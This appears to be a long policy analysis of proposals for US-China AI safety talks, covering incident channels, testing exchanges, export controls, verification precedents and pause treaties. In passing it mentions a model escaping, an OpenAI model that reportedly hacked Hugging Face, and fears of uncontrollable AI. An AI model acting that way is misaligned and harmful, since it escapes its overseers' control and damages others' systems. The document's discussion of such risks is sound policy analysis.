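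It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. Its nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes, several of which test models, though the network itself does not. In both countries, the agencies with real power lack specialists who can evaluate a frontier model. The two presidents can therefore agree to talks that nobody has both the expertise and the authority to carry forward.

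In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose filling this gap with a permanent body. Its officials would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review each incident afterwards. They model it on an existing agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that dialogues survive when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject, and offer both sides something useful. The current AI dialogue is narrow enough, but it depends heavily on Bessent and He Lifeng, and its schedule is already unclear.

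### How hard issues might become easier

Sullivan called the 2024 nuclear statement "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI". Kimmel expects exchanges on common interests to "build a foundation for more ambitious arrangements". ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a similar forecast from Bessent, who said the need to engage in "new areas of risk management" will grow as the technology advances.

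Many advocates expect growing trust to make these predictions come true. A more modest possibility is that small agreements supply tools that larger ones need. For instance, two governments cannot cap models that help people design pathogens until they agree on how to test for that ability. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, draws a comparison with commercial aviation, writing that technicians agreed on how to measure safety before governments agreed on what to do about the measurements. An agreed test would remain useful even if neither government came to trust the other.

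Definitions could work the same way. Chinese state television has asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and technological competition. The Center for American Progress proposes that the two governments define such a threat narrowly at first and widen the definition over time. It also proposes that they then use the definition to decide when to slow AI development, which goes much further than most advocates of small steps would.

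### A small bargain or parallel action

Advocates disagree about whether the governments should promise each other anything at all.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes that the two governments set up a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines around cyber operations that use AI, biological security, escalation by autonomous weapons, theft of models, and use of AI by third parties such as terrorists. This is a small bargain, since each side would presumably accept the red lines only if the other did. Kimmel proposes a smaller first step, in which a working group would begin with information sharing that requires little of either side and then "ratchet up" to technical and political cooperation.

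MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings, that even Triolo's mechanism is too ambitious at this stage. They propose that technical experts from both governments meet often and show each other how they test models and reduce the risks they find. These meetings would not be negotiations, and neither side would adopt a safeguard in exchange for a matching promise or anything else. Red lines might eventually follow, once the exchanges had restored a minimum of trust.

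In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, MacCarthy and Schonander take the idea from Sheehan (2026), who calls it "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan expects each government to reduce AI risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he thinks coordination is unlikely to take the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too".

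Sheehan argues that talks are useful even if each country acts for its own reasons, because they spread good methods. On the podcast he said that Chinese laboratories test for frontier risks far less thoroughly than American ones, partly because they are busy complying with their government's other rules. American officials could learn from China's system of registering and testing models. Some knowledge would be dangerous to share, because a test for an ability can also help engineers build it. Sheehan would accept sharing a technique that made a rival's model, say, 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

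Talks also show each government what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume their rival is neglecting safety to win the race. An American official can't just take a Chinese official's word that he takes a risk "very seriously". But a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Sheehan wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding, which he thinks is possible without trusting its intentions.

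The choice between a bargain and parallel action matters most when one side stops cooperating. If a government limits itself in return for a rival's promise, it has reason to quit if the rival cheats, so it needs a way to check. But a government that tests models for its own protection will keep testing even if its rival stops. Parallel action therefore needs no verification, which is a great advantage between countries that would not let each other's inspectors in.

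Parallel action cannot produce a step that benefits a country only if its rival takes it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing programme loses a country 2 in delays and gains it 5 in safety. The programme is worth having whatever the rival does. Now suppose that a slowdown loses a country 10 in delayed products and gains each of the two countries 6 in safety. A country that slows alone is worse off by 4. If both slow, each loses 10 and gains 12, leaving it better off by 2. But a country that doesn't slow while its rival does gains 6, so each is tempted to leave the slowing to the other. Getting both to slow would take a bargain and some way to enforce it. Sheehan admits that parallel action may not be enough, and regards binding agreements as a bonus.

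The two approaches overlap slightly. MacCarthy and Schonander would "perhaps" add a promise to contact the other side between meetings if something urgent happened, which is very close to the incident channel the governments have since agreed on.

Supporters of the two approaches also draw different lessons from the 2024 nuclear statement. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments had nothing to offer each other in Lima except the timing and context of the announcement, because each already meant to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons for its own reasons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. Kimmel treats the statement as the result of focused work on one subject and would use the same method again.

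MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about the substance, given how little the statement required of either side. But if neither side gave anything up, Lima is not evidence that the two could reach a larger deal that requires concessions.

All these authors want to keep export controls out of the talks. Singer would reject any "chips for safety" deal. Sheehan thinks that safety work done as a half-hearted concession would fail, and that the Americans should walk away if China only wants looser controls. MacCarthy and Schonander add that American officials, for their part, should not use the talks to hold back Chinese models.

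Keeping export controls separate from AI safety may be difficult. Kimmel wanted export controls to stay in the economic channels, but the governments have since put the AI dialogue into those same channels. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that Triolo doubts closer work on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial" of technology. An early test was mildly encouraging. New American chip controls took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, yet Bessent returned describing an understanding on military AI, AsiaOne reported. China has not confirmed that understanding.

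### What former negotiators think is feasible

Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups of experts which topics an official dialogue could handle. Seven were former US government officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six were involved in Track II work on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic, given all the ways such dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel drew the topics from coverage of the new dialogue and from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

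Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials doubted that much of it would happen. They put only two topics above 50 percent feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and close security flaws in open-source software, the freely available code that many systems run on. The Track II group rated nearly every topic as both more feasible and more urgent.

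Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

- AI that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussions on nuclear risk

Only nuclear risk is on both lists. Software repair, one of the former officials' two best prospects, is missing from the combined ranking. The former officials gave the other three leading topics no better than even odds. Kimmel nevertheless recommends starting with the weapons risks, because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align.

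The gap between the groups has at least two possible explanations. One is that former officials have watched Beijing suspend whole sets of talks over unrelated quarrels, and Track II participants, who do not have to commit a government to anything, may underrate that danger. The other is that most of the former officials' experience presumably predates Mythos and the accidents of 2026, which have made both governments take AI risks more seriously, so the seven negotiators could be out of date about AI even if they know Chinese diplomacy well.

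The survey's thirteen participants are too few for a reliable ranking. In a group of seven, changing one person's score from 2 to 5 raises the average by more than 0.4 points, which could easily reorder the topics. Kimmel also chose the participants from professional contacts, plus some referrals for the Track II group, so they may share Kimmel's outlook. The negotiators were all American, and a similar group of former Chinese officials might have rejected some topics or added others. The survey's ranking of biosecurity ahead of software repair is less reliable than its finding that practitioners are more pessimistic than AI safety specialists.

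### Five candidates for a first agreement

Topics also differ in what each government would have to give up and reveal. The table compares five common proposals, including incident reports, which the governments have agreed on in principle but not in detail.

| Topic | Shared interest | Cost | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state groups | Considerable, though Beijing may worry less about foreign terrorists | Low for warnings, high for China if it must restrict open models | Intelligence about the groups |
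| Biological and chemical weapons | Strong | Low | Test details that could help a weapon-maker |
| Nuclear command | Very strong on the launch decision | Low for a statement, higher for rules on warning and targeting software | Some of the most sensitive that either state has |
| Open-source software flaws | Strong, since both countries use much of the same code | Spies lose flaws they might have exploited | Each flaw, until someone repairs it |
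| Incident reports | Strong, since an accident can look like an attack | Embarrassment for the country that reports | What the model could do and how it escaped |

Bessent's preferred subject is misuse of AI by non-state groups, and American and Chinese participants in the Track II talks jointly wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Cooperation on this subject stays easy only while the two sides limit themselves to warnings and advice, because an American request to restrict open-weight models would start a quarrel. MacCarthy and Schonander want the experts to work instead on making open models safer, a technical problem that nobody has solved.

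Work on biological and chemical weapons avoids much of that quarrel. The Asia Society analysis suggests that these risks, along with nuclear and radiological ones, may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants such abilities to spread. Singer proposes that the two sides compare how they organise red teams, the people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The proposal sensibly excludes the prompts they use to extract sensitive data and the specialised biological knowledge they feed into models.

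American experience suggests that developers can share a safety method without handing over the classified tests behind it. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The agency and the company also developed filters for dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers can learn the method through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing a method with Beijing would be a much bigger step.

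Nuclear command is the easiest subject for another declaration, but agreeing on anything more may be harder there than on any other subject. Any rule about the software that detects missiles or proposes targets would raise questions about how each country's system works, and neither military would want to answer them.

Software flaws present the opposite difficulty. Even the first useful exchange is delicate, because anyone who learns of an unrepaired flaw can use it to attack. The Asia Society analysis describes cyber issues as particularly sensitive, given recent revelations about Chinese operations against American infrastructure. The former officials in Kimmel's survey may have been more hopeful because open-source code is public and a repair protects everyone. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help but that the work itself needs close cooperation. Companies could avoid part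 of the problem by reporting flaws directly to the code's maintainers.

For incident reports, the Center for American Progress suggests starting with a case the public already knows about. American officials would brief Chinese officials on how an OpenAI model came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then take questions. The briefing would reveal few secrets and let both sides practise describing an accident before they had to do it in a crisis.

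Biological and chemical testing looks like the best of the five for a first exchange of methods. Both countries have an interest in it, they can discuss it without sharing the most dangerous details, and China would not have to give up its open models just to take part.

### Agreements that restrain nobody

One objection is that these topics are easy because they leave both countries free to build whatever they like. Some supporters of dialogue see that as an advantage. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends crisis channels and talks on shared concerns, and says these would not constrain American AI development.

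Advocates of small steps can accept most of the objection and still defend their proposal, because some dangers can be reduced without mutual restraint. For example, if a Chinese laboratory learned a better test and used it to discover that its new model could help design a pathogen, it could fix the model before release, which would make both countries safer.

Each country can also show restraint on its own. Washington has restricted access to Mythos, and Beijing is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, as MacCarthy has described. Neither is acting because of a deal with the other. Better information about what models can do might lead to more such decisions.

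The claim that talks would reduce the pressure to race is weaker. Sheehan is right that governments without information may imagine the worst, but information can also confirm their fears. If Chinese laboratories test as little as Sheehan says, American officials who saw the evidence might conclude that they had to stay ahead whatever the risks. Talks would then reduce the pressure only if they also led to better testing in China.

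Kimmel concedes that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as wanting to look responsible or to delay binding rules. One way to judge whether a small agreement is useful is to ask who would behave differently because of it. An agreement would change behavior if it led an engineer to adopt a new test or an official to call Beijing about an escaped model. It would not if two presidents only repeated a policy they both already follow, although repeating the policy may make it harder to abandon. By that standard, the exchange on testing that Bessent expected in November would have been worth more than another statement about human control.

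## The case for building leverage first or signing nothing

Some people who support talks with China expect little from them for years. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, would keep the dialogue small, use export controls to widen the American lead, and negotiate limits only after Beijing has lost hope of catching up. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, would have the United States keep talking but never sign anything binding.

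### McGuire's "maximum pressure"

Shortly before the May summit, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese leaders worry less about terrorists with dangerous models than about falling further behind the United States. On this view, they treat safety talks as a way to get American technology, which would explain why the Chinese delegation in Geneva complained about chip controls. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) likewise argues that states often use arms control talks to pursue competitive aims. McGuire's own plan could be an example, since he wants any eventual agreement to preserve the American lead.

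The plan depends on several predictions. China is about eight months behind and thinks it can catch up, so it will refuse any limit that might prevent that, and would probably cheat on any it accepted. But Chinese companies rely on American chips. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. If Washington stopped China from buying, renting and smuggling those chips, and from using American tools to make its own, the American lead could grow to 18 or 24 months. Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on their own models in exchange for limits on American ones. They would comply because the United States, with its better models, could catch them cheating and retaliate.

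McGuire calls a lead of that length "an eternity in AI development". He estimates that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes the leader's models four times as capable, and a 24-month lead makes them 64 times as capable.

McGuire considers two other ways to bring China to a real negotiation, but thinks both are gambles. Washington could loosen the controls and hope that a stronger China behaves well, or it could wait for an AI disaster to frighten both governments, as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow.

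McGuire also doubts that the 2024 nuclear statement can serve as a template. He calls nuclear command "likely a class of one", meaning the only military use of AI where both countries would willingly give up an advantage. Nothing so far contradicts this claim. The Shenzhen understanding looks like a counterexample because it goes beyond nuclear weapons, but China has not confirmed it, and it would leave almost every military use of AI unrestricted. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees a similarity between the nuclear statement and China's September line that AI "must be kept under human control", but that principle is too general to require either military to give anything up.

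### How far behind China is

The eight-month figure matches the result of an American government test. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had yet examined, on nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then gave each model a single ability score, using a method from exam scoring that accounts for the difficulty of each task. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

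The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected, the same model looked only two months behind. It scored 97 percent on one set of mathematics problems, against 100 percent for the best American model, but 44 percent against 78 on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. Developers can prepare for public tests, and a test can no longer separate good models once they all score above 90 percent.

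The same thing happened in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models at one kind of coding. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

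Longer records also show a lag of months. According to Epoch AI, a research group, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts two recent Chinese open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, down from a gap of six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

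The gap between US and Chinese models sounds smaller in points than in months, but a few points can represent several months of work. Stanford's annual AI Index found a difference of 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). In October, Moonshot's next model came fourth in an independent ranking, three points behind the leader, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth in two months, according to ABC News. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

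McGuire's starting figure is therefore well supported. Most 2026 estimates fall between four and nine months, and McGuire has since widened his to between six months and a year. These comparisons mostly use released models, so the real gap would be larger if American laboratories kept their best systems in-house longer than Chinese laboratories do.

### What tighter controls could add

The effect of export controls is harder to judge, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. The gap has not grown steadily in the four years since the controls began. According to The Wire China, Sebastian Mallaby, one of McGuire's colleagues at the Council, concludes that the chip controls have failed and that the two countries need a safety agreement.

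McGuire thinks the controls work but are being evaded. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. The company also allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. If that account is right, China kept pace partly through American technology, and stricter enforcement would hurt its progress. However, Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, says it trained a large model entirely on Chinese-made processors, and that the result matched American releases from February. One such model does not show that China can make enough chips for a whole industry.

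Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on 2 December, has the most useful projections. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. In 2027, strict enforcement that ended smuggling, unlicensed rental and sales of Nvidia's H200 would double the American advantage from six times to 12 times. In the alternative scenario, Trump takes a more transactional line and lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. The table gives the projected American advantage in 2030.

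| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead than a permissive policy would, whether China's chip industry does well or struggles. But if the industry does well, strict enforcement produces the same fivefold advantage in 2030 that a permissive policy would produce if the industry struggled. Some opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that strict controls push China to build that industry. If they are right, tighter controls make it more likely that the industry does well and the US advantage is only fivefold.

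Computing power is not the same as capability, and McGuire gives no calculation for the 18-to-24-month lead. A lead of that size seems possible around 2027, when Rhodium expects strict enforcement to have doubled the advantage, but it is much less certain by 2030. A government that wanted to bargain from its strongest position might therefore have only a year or two to do so.

### Whether a weaker China would sign

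In September McGuire added a historical argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He contends that no trailing state has ever accepted limits on a strategically critical technology before concluding that it had lost the race. He writes that most of the important US-Soviet treaties came when the two countries were roughly equal and kept them that way. His main example of a lopsided deal is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. McGuire thinks Gorbachev signed because the Soviet Union could no longer afford the competition.

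China's record supports the claim that a trailing state refuses limits. According to Haynes (2018), Chinese leaders have declined to join nuclear arms reductions, arguing that their forces are far smaller than America's and Russia's and that the superpowers should cut first.

The same record is a problem for McGuire's remedy, however. China was far behind in nuclear weapons for decades, and it cited the gap as its reason for refusing a deal rather than becoming eager for one. McGuire could reply that China could tolerate being behind because it needed only enough warheads to deter an attack, whereas it may never feel that second-best AI is enough. But in that case Chinese leaders might also respond to a wider gap by spending more and taking greater risks to close it, as Stalin did in 1945, when only the United States had atomic weapons.

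The missile treaty also supports this case less than it seems to. When the United States began deploying its new missiles in Europe in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, and it took nearly three more years to reach the treaty, under a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. American pressure may have contributed, but so did Gorbachev's wish to reform a failing economy. China's economy today is far stronger, relative to the American one, than the Soviet economy was.

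Recent pressure between Washington and Beijing has mostly produced counter-pressure. During 2025 each government imposed trade and technology restrictions on the other, then negotiated to remove them. By the end of the year the Trump administration was holding back new export controls for fear of upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) also attributes the softer American chip policy to worry about trade disruption. China could therefore stop maximum pressure by making it too damaging for the United States to continue. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep Trump from committing fully to strict enforcement.

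A threat usually works better when the target can make it go away. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to reject any slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so they want the United States to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. McGuire, by contrast, would keep export controls off the agenda, so Beijing could not get them lifted by accepting limits. It could gain only American restraint, which China would have to value highly and Washington would have to be willing to give.

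### What a wide lead would do to American interest in limits

Washington might not be willing to sign even a small agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a modest arrangement in which each country warns the other before a very large training run. It appeals to both countries as long as neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. But if a big enough lead brings a lasting advantage, giving warning weakens that advantage, and the leading country has no reason to accept monitoring.

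If McGuire's plan widens the American lead, both countries' limits on the bargaining line move to the right, towards the deals that are best for the United States. China becomes willing to accept worse terms, while the United States needs a deal less and asks for more. The range of deals both would accept therefore shifts in America's favour, but it doesn't necessarily get wider. If the American limit moves further than the Chinese one, the range shrinks and may disappear.

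American leaders could still want limits if they feared their own models. The heads of several American laboratories have called for a slowdown. According to Rhodium, some of them believe the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. A 24-month lead would ease that worry, because the United States could stop for a year and still be ahead. But it could do so without an agreement with China, and the benefit would last only until Chinese laboratories reached the same dangerous capabilities. McGuire's pressure may be better at giving the United States time to be cautious than at producing a treaty.

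### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute's simpler objection is that an AI agreement neither side can check restrains only the side that keeps its word. It gives historical examples of one country that openly left a treaty and another that stayed in and cheated.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It seemed to work for about a decade, but in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. According to R Street, the other navies had by then spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

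Verification did not fail here. Battleships are hard to hide, and Japan gave the notice the treaty required, so the limits bound it until the end of 1936. The treaty was also only one reason for American weakness. The United States had not funded all the ships the treaty allowed, and Congress did not authorise construction up to the limits until 1934.

The naval treaty may be more instructive about McGuire's theory. Japan was the trailing power and accepted three tons of battleship for every five that the United States and Britain each kept, although it had wanted a better ratio. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed that Japan could not win a building race against the United States. The Americans and British also agreed not to strengthen many of their Pacific bases. So a weaker country did sign limits that kept it behind, much as McGuire would predict, but it got something in return.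 Japan then left the treaty when officers who resented the ratio gained influence at home. A country that accepts inferior terms because it is weak has a reason to drop them when it grows stronger. Still, 12 years of restraint would be a remarkable success in AI.

R Street has a stronger example in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street slightly overstates the case when it says the countries that complied never anticipated this, because American officials publicly voiced suspicions soon after an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979.

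The United States also gave up less under the convention than the example suggests. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 for the country's own reasons, so when the Soviets cheated, the convention had not deprived the United States of a weapon it would otherwise have kept. An agreement that nobody can check is most dangerous when it stops a country from doing something it wants to do, as a cap on training would. An exchange of testing methods, like other parallel action, would not restrict either country in this way.

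R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since a model's size is a poor guide to its abilities and permitted research looks the same as forbidden research. Daley is somewhat more hopeful, because data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could require the centres to record how they use their chips. But each extra check can expose secrets, so governments could be less willing to accept better verification. R Street's conclusion is therefore reasonable for a cap on AI development today, but it is no reason to stop looking for a cap that the two countries could check. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

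### Doubts in Congress and some common ground

The Senate would have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds vote, and senators already disagree about talks. Semafor asked three of them after the May summit. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported talks and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Three interviews are too few to show where the Senate stands, but they suggest that opposition to a treaty would not be limited to one party.

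Despite the phrase "maximum pressure", McGuire agrees with the advocates of small steps on several points. He accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping models that could help build biological weapons away from terrorists, and that a dialogue could build relationships for later negotiations. He also wants the talks to cover only safety. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his view that even tougher chip controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". R Street likewise favours crisis channels but objects to putting the Treasury in charge, because finance officials might negotiate binding commitments just to have something to announce at a summit.

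MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with McGuire mainly about what should happen outside the talks. They can leave chip policy to others because they expect no bargain over AI development, while McGuire thinks chip policy will determine whether such a bargain is ever possible. The United States came close to following his advice in November, when it issued a rule on rented chips that addressed one of the loopholes he had named, although it left the H200 licences in place. That pressure did not end the talks, but it has not yet made Beijing more willing to accept limits.

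## The case for opening with a larger deal

McGuire would delay limits on AI until China has fallen further behind, and supporters of small steps would wait until the two governments have learned to work together. Another group of researchers and advocates thinks there may not be time to wait for either. They fear that companies will soon build AI that nobody can control, and they want the first serious proposal to match that danger. Some have drafted a complete treaty, while others ask only that officials discuss the speed of AI development, which neither government's list of results has mentioned.

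### What each proposal asks of China

The most demanding text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The White House uses the word for AI in general. Members would ban training runs of more than a trillion trillion calculations, fewer than the best models of 2023 needed, and monitor runs down to a hundredth of that size. They would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence and track AI chips to catch cheating. People could keep using today's models, but China would have to stop its leading companies from training better ones and let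 foreigners check that they had stopped. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

Plan A would pause new training runs for a shorter time and then resume them. It is the subject of *AI 2040*, a scenario which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The scenario describes year by year how the two countries could delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country publicly declares its computing power, and then the whole world pauses new training runs, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Kimmel dates both steps to 2029 or earlier.

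*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them into data centres that each side could audit. The forecasters think the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the early 2030s, companies would resume training under a limit on capability, which both governments would raise at the same rate. The companies would stop again when AI matched the best human minds, and spend about ten years learning how to make stronger AI safe.

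China would have to open its data centres to American auditors and accept joint inspection of its chip factories' output. In return, it would get enforced parity with the United States in AI, where it is now behind. AI research would also become public, so that dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders.

A treaty could require less at the start. An article in the South China Morning Post in May 2025 proposed a conditional treaty, with limits that would apply only when models came close to being able to cause global threats. An international network of AI safety institutes, which China would join, would decide when the limits applied. Joint control of computing power would replace the American chip restrictions. A government that thinks dangerous AI is decades away gives up little by signing such a treaty. Complying would be harder later, when the institutes told a country to stop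 work on a model it had spent billions on.

The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to ask outright whether China would help develop ways to pace AI, meaning to slow it when it becomes dangerous, though it did not expect a treaty from the September talks. It argued that the two sides would not need to trust each other as long as each understood what an uncontrolled model could do to its own country. It suggested five results: an urgent channel, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing with a date for its next meeting, a promise by both countries to publish their research on controlling AI, and a statement by the two presidents about loss of control. The September summit produced the urgent channel and a regular dialogue, but it did not explicitly task the dialogue with discussing pacing.

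On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the most famous text of the summer. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, meaning AI that builds better AI. They asked nothing of China directly. Both *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (The Decoder) and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) note that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

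Anthropic's Dario Amodei has gone further in what he proposes for the US, but not much further in what he proposes with China. His September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every laboratory, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes an American law that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He welcomes the new incident channel and still wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also backs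 three bills in Congress aimed at restraining China. He therefore offers China little in exchange for its cooperation.

Plan A's supporters think this leaves out the most important party. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making AI safe will require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so China has to take part. Lifland wants the United States to pause its own AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then to negotiate hard for Plan A or a longer halt. If negotiations failed and Chinese leaders were set on racing, American companies would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing. The opening bid would therefore include an American sacrifice, rather than only demanding one from China.

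### The reasons for asking for so much

One reason to open with a larger deal is that politicians seldom pay attention to AI for long. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, called on Trump to seek an AI deal during "the current policy window", before Beijing had fully turned its industry towards AI. The South China Morning Post article described the following month's tariff truce as another window. Neither window led to an AI agreement. But new models and alarming accidents revived interest, and AI came up at all three of the two presidents' meetings in 2026, so the opportunity had not gone for good.

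Attention seems to come in bursts that nobody can schedule. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. This is a good reason to write Plan A but a weaker reason to propose it to Beijing now, because a government that refuses it in a quiet year may find it harder to accept the same text after a disaster.

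Advocates of a larger deal also worry that a small one will replace it. Leaders who sign something can claim success, voters relax, and officials move on to the next problem. Officials can claim success for even less than a signed agreement. Bessent counted the AI talks among the three main achievements of the May summit, four months before they began.

Critics of the AI companies make a similar complaint about weak slowdowns. Anthropic has promised not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off by using up the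 political will for a better one while computing power keeps accumulating. Even so, its author thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none. A hotline uses up much less political will than a pause, so the warning applies to it only weakly.

Research on climate policy provides experimental evidence for this worry. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy. Support for the tax fell when participants could also choose a cheap measure that signed households up for green electricity by default. The researchers think this measure gave people false hope of solving the problem at little cost. The drop disappeared when participants learned how little the measure would achieve and the tax looked less expensive.

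Given this result, officials who announce an incident channel could take the easy precaution of saying plainly that it does nothing to slow AI. The result also suggests that the danger depends on whether there is a larger deal to displace. The participants were considering a carbon tax, whereas Trump rejects even modest guardrails, so the September agreement probably did not displace one. It could do more harm if a serious accident made limits popular and governments cited the hotline as their response.

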